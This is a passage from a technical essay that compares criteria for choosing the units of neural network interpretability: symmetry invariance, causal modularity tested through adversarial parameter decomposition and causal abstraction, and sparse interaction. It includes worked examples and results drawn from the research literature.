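One neuron is active in the first version and two in the second, so the number of active neurons isn't a property of the function. The direction moves from $(1,0)$ to $(0.71, 0.71)$ but contributes 3 to the output in both versions.

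If we now add a ReLU after the hidden state, the original layer maps the states $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, which lead to outputs of 1 and 0. If we rotate the states first, they become $(-1.41, 0)$ and $(-0.71, -0.71)$, and ReLU maps both to $(0, 0)$. No choice of later weights can recover the difference, so this rotation changes the function.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identified which matrices, applied before a nonlinear function, have the same effect as some matrix applied after it. For ReLU, these matrices can only reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors, while for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only reordering is possible. They also proved that if the ReLU symmetries map a finite set of directions to itself, every direction in the set lies along a neuron's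 axis. Such a set cannot include the diagonal $(1,1)$, because rescaling the first neuron can turn it into $(2,1)$, $(3,1)$ and infinitely many other directions.

### Privileged does not mean meaningful

This theorem gives a precise reason to call the neuron basis of a ReLU layer privileged, and Godfrey and colleagues tested whether that basis matters for interpretation. They counted how many units in a layer of an image classifier matched a human concept, then rotated the layer's axes and counted again. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as the rotation grew. It didn't fall in a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at that point, and it rose in ConvNeXt, another architecture without a ReLU there. The two models without the ReLU also had far fewer matching units before rotation.

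So the nonlinearity seems to push some concepts towards the neuron axes. But a privileged axis need not have a single meaning. For example, one ResNet50 neuron, which lies on such an axis, responds to both lipstick and wild boars. The theorem also covers only directions that the architecture picks out regardless of the weights. A feature in superposition may lie along $(1,1)$ in one version of a network and $(2,1)$ in another. A method that uses the weights or activations can track it between them.

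An axis can even be special for reasons unrelated to the function the network computes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed that individual coordinates of the residual stream are more significant than other directions, even though the stream can be rotated freely. After ruling out layer normalization and rounding errors, the researchers tentatively attributed this to Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training, because it rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation with experiments on a model with 12 million parameters, in which the special coordinates disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. Rotating a trained model would also remove them without changing its output, so they reflect how the model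 was trained but are a poor guide to how its computation divides into parts.

### Which measurements survive

Researchers usually judge candidate units by measuring something, so it's worth checking the common measurements against the same symmetries.

| Measurement | Rescaling ReLU neurons | Inserting $A$ between queries and keys | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between outputs | same | same | same |
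| Rank of a weight matrix | same | same | same |
| Norm (overall size) of a weight matrix | changes | changes | same |
| Cosine similarity of two activations | changes | changes | same |
| Variance of one coordinate | changes | changes | changes |

The first row assumes that the intervention is transformed along with the coordinates. Setting a ReLU neuron to zero has the same effect at any scale, but inserting $A$ can change what information is removed by setting the first coordinate of a key to zero.

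Ranking neurons by variance to decide which to prune is unreliable, because rescaling the neurons can produce any order. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) instead multiplies each neuron's variance by the squared size of its output weights. If the activation grows by a factor of $s$, the variance grows by $s^2$ and the squared size of the output weights shrinks by $s^2$, so the ranking stays the same.

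Cosine similarity has the same weakness wherever the architecture allows uneven stretching. The keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, but doubling their first coordinate gives $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.6. Halving the first coordinate of every query keeps the attention scores the same. Yao and colleagues point out that this affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys with high cosine similarity to others, since it can discard different keys in two versions of one model. They propose measuring the distance between keys by

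$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = (k_1-k_2)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[qq^\top]\,(k_1-k_2),$$

where the average is over the queries $q$ that actually occur. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and it is invariant.

A related mistake is to treat two vectors as the same kind of object because both are lists of the same length. A steering vector, which an analyst adds to activations, transforms as $v \mapsto Av$. A linear probe, which estimates a property from a weighted sum of the activations, transforms as $w \mapsto A^{-\top}w$. Suppose both are $(1,1)$. If the first coordinate of every activation doubles, the steering vector becomes $(2,1)$ and the probe becomes $(0.5,1)$, and their cosine similarity drops from 1 to 0.8. Whether a probe and a steering vector have the same direction therefore depends on a choice of geometry.

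Even the number of units can depend on the coordinates. Parallel analysis is a statistical method for deciding how many components a dataset has. One version shuffles each coordinate's values separately and keeps only the components with more variance than the shuffled data has. Suppose all the data lie on one line. If the line runs along the first axis, shuffling doesn't change the variance along it, so the method finds no components. If the line runs diagonally, shuffling breaks the correlation between the coordinates and lowers the variance along the line, so the method finds one component.

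Karasan shows that this happens in real models. Rotating the residual stream changed the component count for a median of 76% of passages in four of the models, while repeating the analysis with new random shuffles changed it for only 6%. In a simplified version that isolates the cause, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. The changes were mostly small (a median of two components out of nearly forty), but a check that varied only the random seed would have made the count look reliable.

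SAEs depend less on coordinates, but only in some parts of the network. When activations change from $h$ to $Ah + t$, an SAE's encoder and dictionary can change to keep every latent's activation the same. But the training objective measures error by squared distance, and Yao and colleagues note that only rotations and reflections preserve this. An SAE trained on the residual stream therefore respects the rotation and reflection symmetry there. In a ReLU layer, multiplying one neuron's activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged, but errors in that neuron would then dominate the objective, and the SAE could learn a different dictionary.

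The parameter decomposition method of Bushnaq and colleagues is mostly invariant under reparameterization. It evaluates subcomponents by how ablating them changes the output, and a rank-one piece of a matrix keeps its rank in any coordinates. However, its training objective includes an L2 penalty, which depends on the scale of the weights.

### The dispute over sharp minima

Machine learning researchers had already learned this lesson from studying flat and sharp minima. A minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. It is flat if the error rises slowly around it and sharp if the error rises quickly. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 1997 that networks at flat minima do better on new data, and later experiments seemed to support this.

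*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used the rescaling symmetry to challenge this explanation. Consider a single ReLU neuron with input weight $a$ and output weight $b$, trained on one example whose input and target are both 1. Its error is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $ab=1$, and the largest curvature in any direction is then $a^2+b^2$. This is 2 at $a=b=1$ and about 100 at $a=10$, $b=0.1$. Both networks compute the same function, so the sharper one can't do any worse on new data.

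Dinh and colleagues proved that in networks of this kind, every minimum with nonzero curvature has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the surrounding region where the error stays low, but this volume is infinite at every minimum, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Their second argument keeps the weights the same but describes them with different variables. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) replied in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that curvature compares a rise in error with a distance, and that the rule for measuring distance, called the metric, has to change with the variables. Suppose the curvature is 100 in terms of a weight $\theta$, and we switch to $\psi = 10\theta$. The raw curvature falls to 1, but the metric falls from 1 to 0.01, so their ratio stays at 100.

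This answers the second argument but not the first. The points $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ are different weights described with the same variables, and Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries to future work. Their result also holds for any metric, so someone still has to choose one. Once the metric is explicit, flatness is a well-defined property of the weights and the metric together.

### Too much invariance

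A similarity measure that is invariant under too many transformations can fail to distinguish between layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows this for measures that compare two layers' activations and are unchanged by any invertible linear map. Such a measure gives the same score to every layer that has at least as many neurons as there are examples, provided the examples' activations are linearly independent.

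One network with two neurons represents a cat as $(1,0)$ and a dog as $(0,1)$, while another represents them as $(1,0)$ and $(1, 0.01)$, which are nearly identical. An invertible matrix turns the first pair into the second, so a measure that is unchanged by all invertible matrices can't detect that the first network separates the animals much more clearly.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether each measure could match a layer in one network to the same layer in another, using ten convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which is unchanged by any invertible linear map, succeeded 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is unchanged only by rotations and uniform scaling, succeeded 99.3% of the time. The gap was much smaller in transformers, where every measure they tried did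 reasonably well.

CKA doesn't settle which invariances are right. Rescaling individual ReLU neurons changes CKA's value but not the network's function. Adding invariance to this rescaling would make CKA invariant to every invertible linear map, since any such map can be built from rotations and separate rescalings of the coordinates, and CKA would lose the benefit of not having that invariance. Godfrey and colleagues instead built a version for ReLU layers that is invariant to reordering and rescaling neurons but not to rotation. The right invariances therefore depend on which part of the network is being studied.

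### What invariance can and cannot select

Invariance rules out a single coordinate of the residual stream as a unit of the function, however prominent it is in one set of weights. It also rules out an individual query or key coordinate in a head without RoPE. In a head with RoPE, it rules out the axes within the plane that each pair of coordinates spans, but not the plane itself.

Invariance does badly on the uniqueness test, because a change of coordinates turns every decomposition into a corresponding one in the new coordinates. If a weight matrix $W$ is a sum of pieces $u_i v_i^\top$, then in new coordinates the matrix $BWA$ is the sum of the pieces $(Bu_i)(v_i^\top A)$. This is true of any pieces, sensible or not, so even a unit that tracks French before token 500 and German afterwards has a counterpart in every equivalent network. The exception is a ReLU layer, where the symmetries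 alone single out the neuron axes, but only if the analyst ignores everything the network has learned.

The invariance criterion, by design, makes units independent of the analyst's choice of coordinates, but not of other choices, such as the size of an SAE's dictionary. The analyst must also decide how much invariance to require beyond the architecture's own symmetries, and Kornblith and colleagues' result shows that this decision matters.

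Invariance and projectibility don't always go together. The French-German unit is invariant but predicts badly. Flatness isn't invariant, yet Dinh and colleagues accept that among the minima training finds, flatter ones tend to generalize better. Flatness can still help predict generalization because training favors some equivalent weights over others. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that gradient descent depends on the scale of the weights, and Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights develop similar directions of large variance.

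A critic could object that a trained network has one particular set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about that network. Yao and colleagues agree, but they think this fact concerns the weights and the training procedure, not the function the network computes. Generalizing from it requires showing that it recurs across training runs.

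## Causal modularity: parts that can be changed separately

Invariance can't distinguish a sensible decomposition from a contrived one. Causal modularity is a stricter criterion, because it requires that we can change or remove each unit separately and that each has its own effect on what the network does.

### Intervening on one part at a time

Causal modularity comes from the philosophy of causation. On James Woodward's influential account, X causes Y if some way of changing X alone would also change Y. A set of such relationships is modular if we can disrupt one and leave the others intact. For example, unplugging a kettle doesn't change how the oven responds to its dial. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply this idea to computations. Among other things, they require that interventions on two different variables have the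 same combined result in either order.

Craver's test of mutual manipulability adds the requirement that changing the behaviour should also change the part. The six neurons that handle the word "an" could meet both requirements, because removing them spoils the model's predictions after "an", and they should become active when "an" appears in the text. The test needs a different reading for weights, because a trained network's weights stay the same whatever the input. However, whether the output depends on a particular piece of the weights can vary with the input. A piece is modular in this sense if the network needs it for some inputs and removing it does no harm on the others.

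The identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, shows how causal modularity can favour one exact decomposition over another. Suppose the only inputs are (1,0) and (0,1). If we split the matrix along the axes, removing the second piece has no effect on (1,0) and maps (0,1) to zero. If we split it along the diagonals, removing either piece changes the output for both inputs. So only the axis pieces are modular. With the inputs (1,1) and (1,−1), the diagonal pieces would be modular instead.

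### Splitting a language model's weights

The most developed method for finding such pieces is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to their small language model. They assume that a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find.

The method starts by writing each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder:

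$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

The vector $V_c$ determines which input direction a subcomponent responds to, and $U_c$ determines what it adds to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for computations in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

A second network reads the model's activations and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there. A value of 0 means that removing all or part of it should make no difference. To check this, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

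$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $g_c = 1$, the multiplier is always 1. If $g_c = 0.6$, it can be anything from 0.6 to 1, and if $g_c = 0$, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The output should stay nearly the same for every combination of values of $r_c$. In other words, every subset of subcomponents that contains the important ones must be enough to produce the output.

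This is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so VPD should count both as important.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses two kinds of sample. Some values of $r_c$ are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the combination that does the most damage. Further penalties push the importances towards zero and discourage any subcomponent from being important too often, which Bushnaq and colleagues justify partly by counting bits.

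Two methods from 2025, both studied mainly on toy models, led up to VPD. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in which every component was a full vector of weights and took up as much memory as the whole model. APD also estimated importance from gradients, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) could handle larger networks because it used rank-one subcomponents, a trained importance function and random ablations. But it had no penalty on frequent use and no adversary. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions on random ablations alone, an adversary could still find combinations of ablations that made the output worse than random.

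### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the strict requirement with a decomposition that is obviously wrong. It has one component for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component, which is never important, makes the components sum to the original weights. If we test this decomposition by removing every unimportant component, it reproduces the network perfectly. But it is only a lookup table that we could build without examining how the network works.

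We can see this in a network with two weights, (2, 3), whose output is $2x_1 + 3x_2$. The input (1,1) gives 5 and the input (1,2) gives 8. We can invent the component (5,0) for the first input and (8,0) for the second, which leaves a remainder of (−11, 3), so that all three sum to (2, 3). For each input, keeping only the important component, the one we invented for it, gives the correct output.

The trick fails the strict test. On the input (1,1), the component (8,0) has an importance of 0, so we should be able to leave it in without changing the output. But the weights are then (13,0), and the output is 13 instead of 5. The components (2,0) and (0,3) don't have this problem. On the input (1,0), only the first matters, and we can leave in as much of the second as we like.

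Under the strict test, explanations can also be combined. If one set of components explains the model's output on one sentence and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both. An analyst could therefore, in principle, build an account of the whole model from explanations of single sentences. With the lookup table, combining two explanations makes both fail.

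### How well the parts come apart

The decomposition covers 24 weight matrices, six in each of the model's four layers, but not the embedding matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 of them remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, are active at each token position, including 19 in the second layer and 92 in the last.

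The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, where lower is better. Keeping all the subcomponents but leaving out the remainder gives a loss of 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above zero gives 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. So the subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant together still improve prediction somewhat.

The adversary does much more damage. In this test it had to use the same values of $r_c$ for all 128 passages in a batch, and it had a fixed number of steps to improve them.

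| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the model does much worse than that, even though the adversary could weaken subcomponents only as far as their importance allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the decomposition is somewhat robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160.

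The experiment that replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders is more favourable to VPD. In one version, the researchers trained the transcoders to preserve the model's final output. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received one another's errors. Transcoders trained with the errors also did badly when the errors were absent, which suggests they had learned to compensate for one another. VPD's subcomponents raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both conditions, and also when the researchers replaced only one MLP at a time. The best transcoders were therefore more accurate in the conditions they had trained for, but VPD's subcomponents were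 much less sensitive to changes elsewhere in the model.

### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, even in principle. In a network that uses superposition, circuits that aren't needed for the current input still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 such circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Most of this cancels out, leaving a total that is typically about 1 in size. But an adversary who removes the roughly 5,000 negative contributions leaves a total of about 50. To withstand such an adversary, VPD would have to count all 10,000 circuits as important, leaving no short description of what the network is doing.

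This is why the adversary has to use one set of values for a whole batch. A set that exploits the noise on one passage is unlikely to work on 127 others, whereas a systematic flaw in the decomposition should show up on many. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing the adversary's strength based on practical needs. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, will remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and hope that everything else stays the same. The decomposition has to survive ablations like that, but it doesn't matter much if it fails under a combination nobody would ever try.

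That is sensible engineering, but it makes what counts as a part depend partly on the analyst's purposes. Kaiser's realist could reply that what the parts are is a matter of fact once the analyst has specified the ablations, the inputs and the acceptable error. But two analysts with different purposes could then accept different decompositions of the same model.

How much this matters depends on whether there is a gap, as there might be with the 70% threshold for microbial species. If a decomposition held steady against increasingly strong adversaries until they began to exploit noise, any adversary strength within the steady range would do. The table shows no such range, since the divergences rise at every step. Better training might produce one, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robust decompositions are possible. Training decompositions against adversaries of different strengths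 and checking whether the same subcomponents result would be even more informative.

By contrast, the threshold for calling a subcomponent active seems to matter little. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 increases the loss only from 2.94 to 3.02.

### Three grades of modularity

VPD is an attempt to find all of a network's parts at once. We can also ask whether two particular functions have separate parts. Neuroscientists test this by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applied this idea to three kinds of network.

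The researchers distinguish three grades of modularity. In the strictest, the two functions use different neurons. In the next, they use perpendicular subspaces, which become visible after a rotation. In the loosest, the separation may use any invertible linear map that doesn't stretch the space too unevenly. Each grade includes the one before it. In every case, they trained a map that divides a layer's activations into a block for the first function, a block for the second and a block for everything else.

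They could test this directly in recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and feed their own activations back in. The networks had learned 11 tasks from cognitive psychology, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They set one block to zero at every step and measured the damage to both tasks. Their dissociation score is high if zeroing each block damages only that block's own task.

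For the vision and language models, they looked at which inputs lie close together in each block. They tested the image classifier Swin-Base on images that each shared their content with 99 others and their artistic style with another 99. They counted how many more style matches the style block found than the content block did, and how many more content matches the content block found than the style block did. For language, they compared a block for syntax with a block for meaning. A score of 0.94 for syntax means that the meaning block found only 6% as many grammatical matches as the syntax block did.

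| Measure | Neurons | Rotated subspaces | Linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with softplus: dissociation score | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Recurrent network with tanh: dissociation score | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Vision: style matches, ratio between blocks | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Vision: content matches, ratio between blocks | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Language: syntax score | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
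| Language: meaning score | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The two recurrent networks use different nonlinear functions, softplus (a smoothed version of ReLU) and tanh (an S-shaped curve). In the softplus network, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, so the tasks can be separated by neuron. In the tanh network only 30% did, and removing neurons damaged both tasks. A search for a better assignment of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. The tanh network's two tasks can be separated fairly well after a rotation, though earlier researchers had concluded from neuron-level results like these that tanh networks aren't modular. So a network's functions need not divide along its neuron axes, even though those axes are privileged in both networks.

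The results for vision and language are weaker evidence of causal modularity, because no part of the models was removed. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to separate findings about correlation from findings about intervention, and nearest-neighbour results are correlational. They show that information about style is concentrated in one block, but not that removing the block would impair the model's ability to process style. Saha and colleagues agree that behavioural tests should come next.

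The researchers also chose both functions in advance. The map separates syntax from meaning because they trained it to, and it might divide the layer differently for another pair of functions. In some cases, the third block holds information that both tasks can use. The components are therefore defined relative to a pair of functions, and it isn't clear that such components would fit together into a decomposition of the whole layer.

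### Almost any algorithm will fit

Moving from neurons to rotations to linear maps generally reveals more modularity. Saha and colleagues stop at linear maps, and they report control experiments meant to check that their maps reveal structure instead of creating it. But a network's variables might be stored nonlinearly, so we could also try nonlinear maps.

Researchers usually approach this question through causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on one match interventions on the other. Suppose a network is given two pairs of symbols and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm compares the symbols within each pair and then compares the two results. Given A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so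 the answer is "no". We then replace the value of the part of the network thought to represent the first comparison with the value it has on D, E, F, F, where the first pair doesn't match. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should become "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer predicted by the algorithm.

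The map matters, as a small circuit from Geiger and colleagues illustrates. Of its two internal variables, $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ records the final answer, which the circuit computes in one step from all four symbols. The output copies $D_2$. Neither variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can define $B_2$ as true whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, which is exactly when the second pair matches. Described with $D_1$ and $B_2$, the circuit compares each pair and then compares the results. Defining $B_2$ this way resembles defining "green" from "grue" and "bleen". Intervening reveals that this description is contrived, because to change the first comparison alone we have to override $D_1$ and also rewrite the rule for $D_2$.

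Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such redescriptions almost always exist if the map is unrestricted. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, that the algorithm fits inside the network, and that the network solves the task. Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use values arising from real inputs. Roughly, since each input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them, compute the value required by the algorithm, and choose activations that lead to the right output.

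The researchers then trained such maps on a network with three layers of 16 neurons for the task with two pairs. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as if the network no longer kept the comparisons there in a usable form, but with a nonlinear map it was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps even reached more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

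The results were similar with Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and chooses one accordingly. Nonlinear maps perfectly matched this algorithm to models with random weights, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their match improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

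An algorithm that copies the first symbol and works from there failed on the small network, staying near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

Analysts who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, passing the test means nothing. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to favour linear maps because these closely track what the models can do, but they admit that they can't justify this preference formally.

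### Three replies

One reply is that the successful maps are overfitted. Sutter and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since one of their maps had low accuracy on sentences whose names had not appeared in its training data. But in their other experiments the maps worked on new examples of the same kind, so testing on ordinary held-out data doesn't reveal the problem.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. Decades ago, Hilary Putnam and John Searle made similar arguments that, on a loose definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues say that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map gives us control over the network's behaviour, but they deny that every such implementation explains the behaviour. A good explanation also predicts what happens in new cases. For example, if a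 child sorts pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by comparing the two items in each pair, we would expect the child to be able to sort pairs of arrows too. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in an unfamiliar currency.

A third reply is to make the test harder. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten systems whose correct high-level description is known, including a gas, a predator-prey model and a classic microprocessor, and added deliberately wrong descriptions. They compared more than thirty ways of scoring a description. Only causal measures reliably distinguished correct descriptions from wrong ones, and only if they also disturbed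 the parts of the system that the description leaves out. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the errors in two of six experiments with subtle errors. Their own measure detected them in all six, but in only four when it left the omitted parts undisturbed.

VPD uses the same principle, since its adversary disturbs exactly what the decomposition treats as unimportant. But Méloux and colleagues concede that their measure doesn't rule out contrived maps. It tests a description that someone has already proposed, and a sufficiently complicated map could still pass.

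The dilemma doesn't affect VPD directly, because the method doesn't start from an algorithm and its units are pieces of the network's own weights, which feed into the network's own nonlinear functions. But the importance function could reintroduce a flexible map. Judging by its dimensions, this function has about 400 million parameters in its transformer layers alone, six times as many as the model being decomposed. It could in principle compute the model's answer and then mark as important whichever subcomponents happen to produce that answer, much as the lookup table does. The requirement to survive ablations prevents this only to the extent that the decomposition is actually robust to them.

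### Uniqueness, independence and projectibility

Causal modularity does better than invariance on the uniqueness test, because we can use it to choose between exact decompositions, as we did with the identity matrix. But it can fail to give a unique answer when subcomponents are redundant. Suppose an output is the smaller of 1 and $a + b$, where subcomponents A and B contribute $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. Keeping either one holds the output at 1, whatever we do to the other, so "only A is important" and "only B is important" both pass VPD's strict test. Language models do contain such backups, including the six "an" neurons. So, as Joshi and colleagues warn, ablating a circuit doesn't establish that the behaviour has a unique location.

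Working with weights makes the results depend on one fewer choice by the analyst. Someone who ablates an activation has to decide whether to replace it with zero, its average or its value on another input, and these can give different results. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid that decision by ablating weights, but they still have to set the strength of the adversary and the penalties. The number of live subcomponents hardly changes when they allow for more, but the subcomponents themselves match only loosely across random seeds.

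Joshi and colleagues compare choosing interventions to choosing instruments. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. On this view, a wider range of interventions uncovers more of the structure already in the network. This is plausible for ablations but much less so for nonlinear maps, which can find an algorithm in a network with random weights, so some of the structure must come from the maps themselves.

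Causal modularity contributes most to projectibility, because if we know that a part is separable, we already know something about what will happen when we remove it. The best evidence for VPD is of this kind. Its subcomponents held up when the researchers changed how they replaced the MLPs, and editing one of them changed the model's emoticons as expected. However, the 160-step search found ablations whose effects the importances badly mispredict. Predictions can also fail on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit whose removal suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts but which proved brittle on a different set. Similarly, an intervention that makes a model refuse the harmful requests in a benchmark may fail on a new jailbreak.

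## Sparse interaction: units that affect few others

The third criterion is that each unit should affect, and depend on, only a few others. A unit that affects hundreds of others may be hard to explain even if an analyst can remove it cleanly. Let $E_{ij}$ be the strength with which unit $j$ in one layer influences unit $i$ in the next. Interaction is sparse if all but a few entries in each row and column of $E$ are zero or negligible.

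Sparse activation, in which few of a layer's units are active on any one input, is a different property. A unit that is rarely active can still affect every unit in the next layer when it is. And if a layer doubles each of its inputs, all its units may be active all the time, though each input affects only one output. Activity can also overstate how many units have much influence. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured how much each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places) contributed to the top-scoring class in ResNet-50. In every layer they examined, contribution was concentrated in fewer channels than activity was.

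Sparse interaction also differs from causal modularity, which requires that removing a unit has a distinct effect on the output. A unit that records the language of a text could influence hundreds of others, and removing it could still have a distinct effect. In a chain of ten units, each influences only the next, but removing any of them breaks the chain, so their effects on the output aren't separate.

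### Rooms and cubicles

The idea comes from the study of complex systems. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room become nearly equal within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and is affected only by their average temperatures in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough.

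Simon put the rates of heat flow between cubicles in a matrix. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and the entries outside the blocks are all zero or small. He called such a system nearly decomposable.

In a building, it is obvious what the cubicles are. In a network, whether there are any blocks can depend on the choice of units. Suppose four neurons feed four neurons in the next layer, with no nonlinearity, through the matrix

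$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every neuron in the first layer affects every neuron in the second. Now describe each layer with four new units: $(x_1+x_3)/\sqrt2$, $(x_2+x_4)/\sqrt2$, $(x_1-x_3)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_2-x_4)/\sqrt2$. The same map becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3&0&0\\3&4&0&0\\0&0&2&1\\0&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sums now affect only sums, and the differences affect only differences.

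Any single linear map, even a random one, has units that interact sparsely. The singular value decomposition gives units for the two layers that make the map's matrix diagonal, so each unit in the first layer affects at most one in the second. Sparse interaction is therefore informative only if the same units must also suit nonlinear functions, other layers or many different inputs.

### Measuring an interaction

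Analysts can measure interactions by reading the weights, by calculating gradients (how fast one value changes as another does), or by removing units and recording what happens. These methods can give different results even for a single neuron, such as $y = \text{ReLU}(2a + 2b - 3)$, where $a$ and $b$ are units in the previous layer.

| Measure of $a$'s influence on $y$ | $a=1,\ b=1$ | $a=1,\ b=0$ |
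|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in $y$ when $a$ is set to zero | 1 | 0 |

Gradient times activation assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero, but here ReLU keeps the output from falling below zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope as all the inputs are scaled together from zero to their actual values, which splits the output of 1 equally between $a$ and $b$. On the second input, only the weight indicates a connection.

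When $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, removing either one lowers $y$ by 1, but removing both also lowers it by only 1. The separate effects don't sum to the joint effect, so $a$ and $b$ interact with each other as well as with $y$.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients tend to underestimate the effect of removing a unit when that effect passes through a saturated attention head, one that barely responds to small changes. Raw weights can also be misleading, because they depend on how the neurons are scaled.

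The rule for removing units can matter even more. In their VPD study, Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the small language model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", which it does with a probability of 0.586. When they required the circuit to survive adversarial ablations, it had 150 subcomponents. Without that requirement, six were enough and raised the probability to 0.895. The same six also produced "her" after "The lady lost". But adversarial ablations then reduced the probability to below 0.0005, apparently because the six do nothing to suppress competing predictions. An analyst who used only the weaker test would conclude that the computation was far simpler than it is.

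### Clusters of neurons and a change of basis

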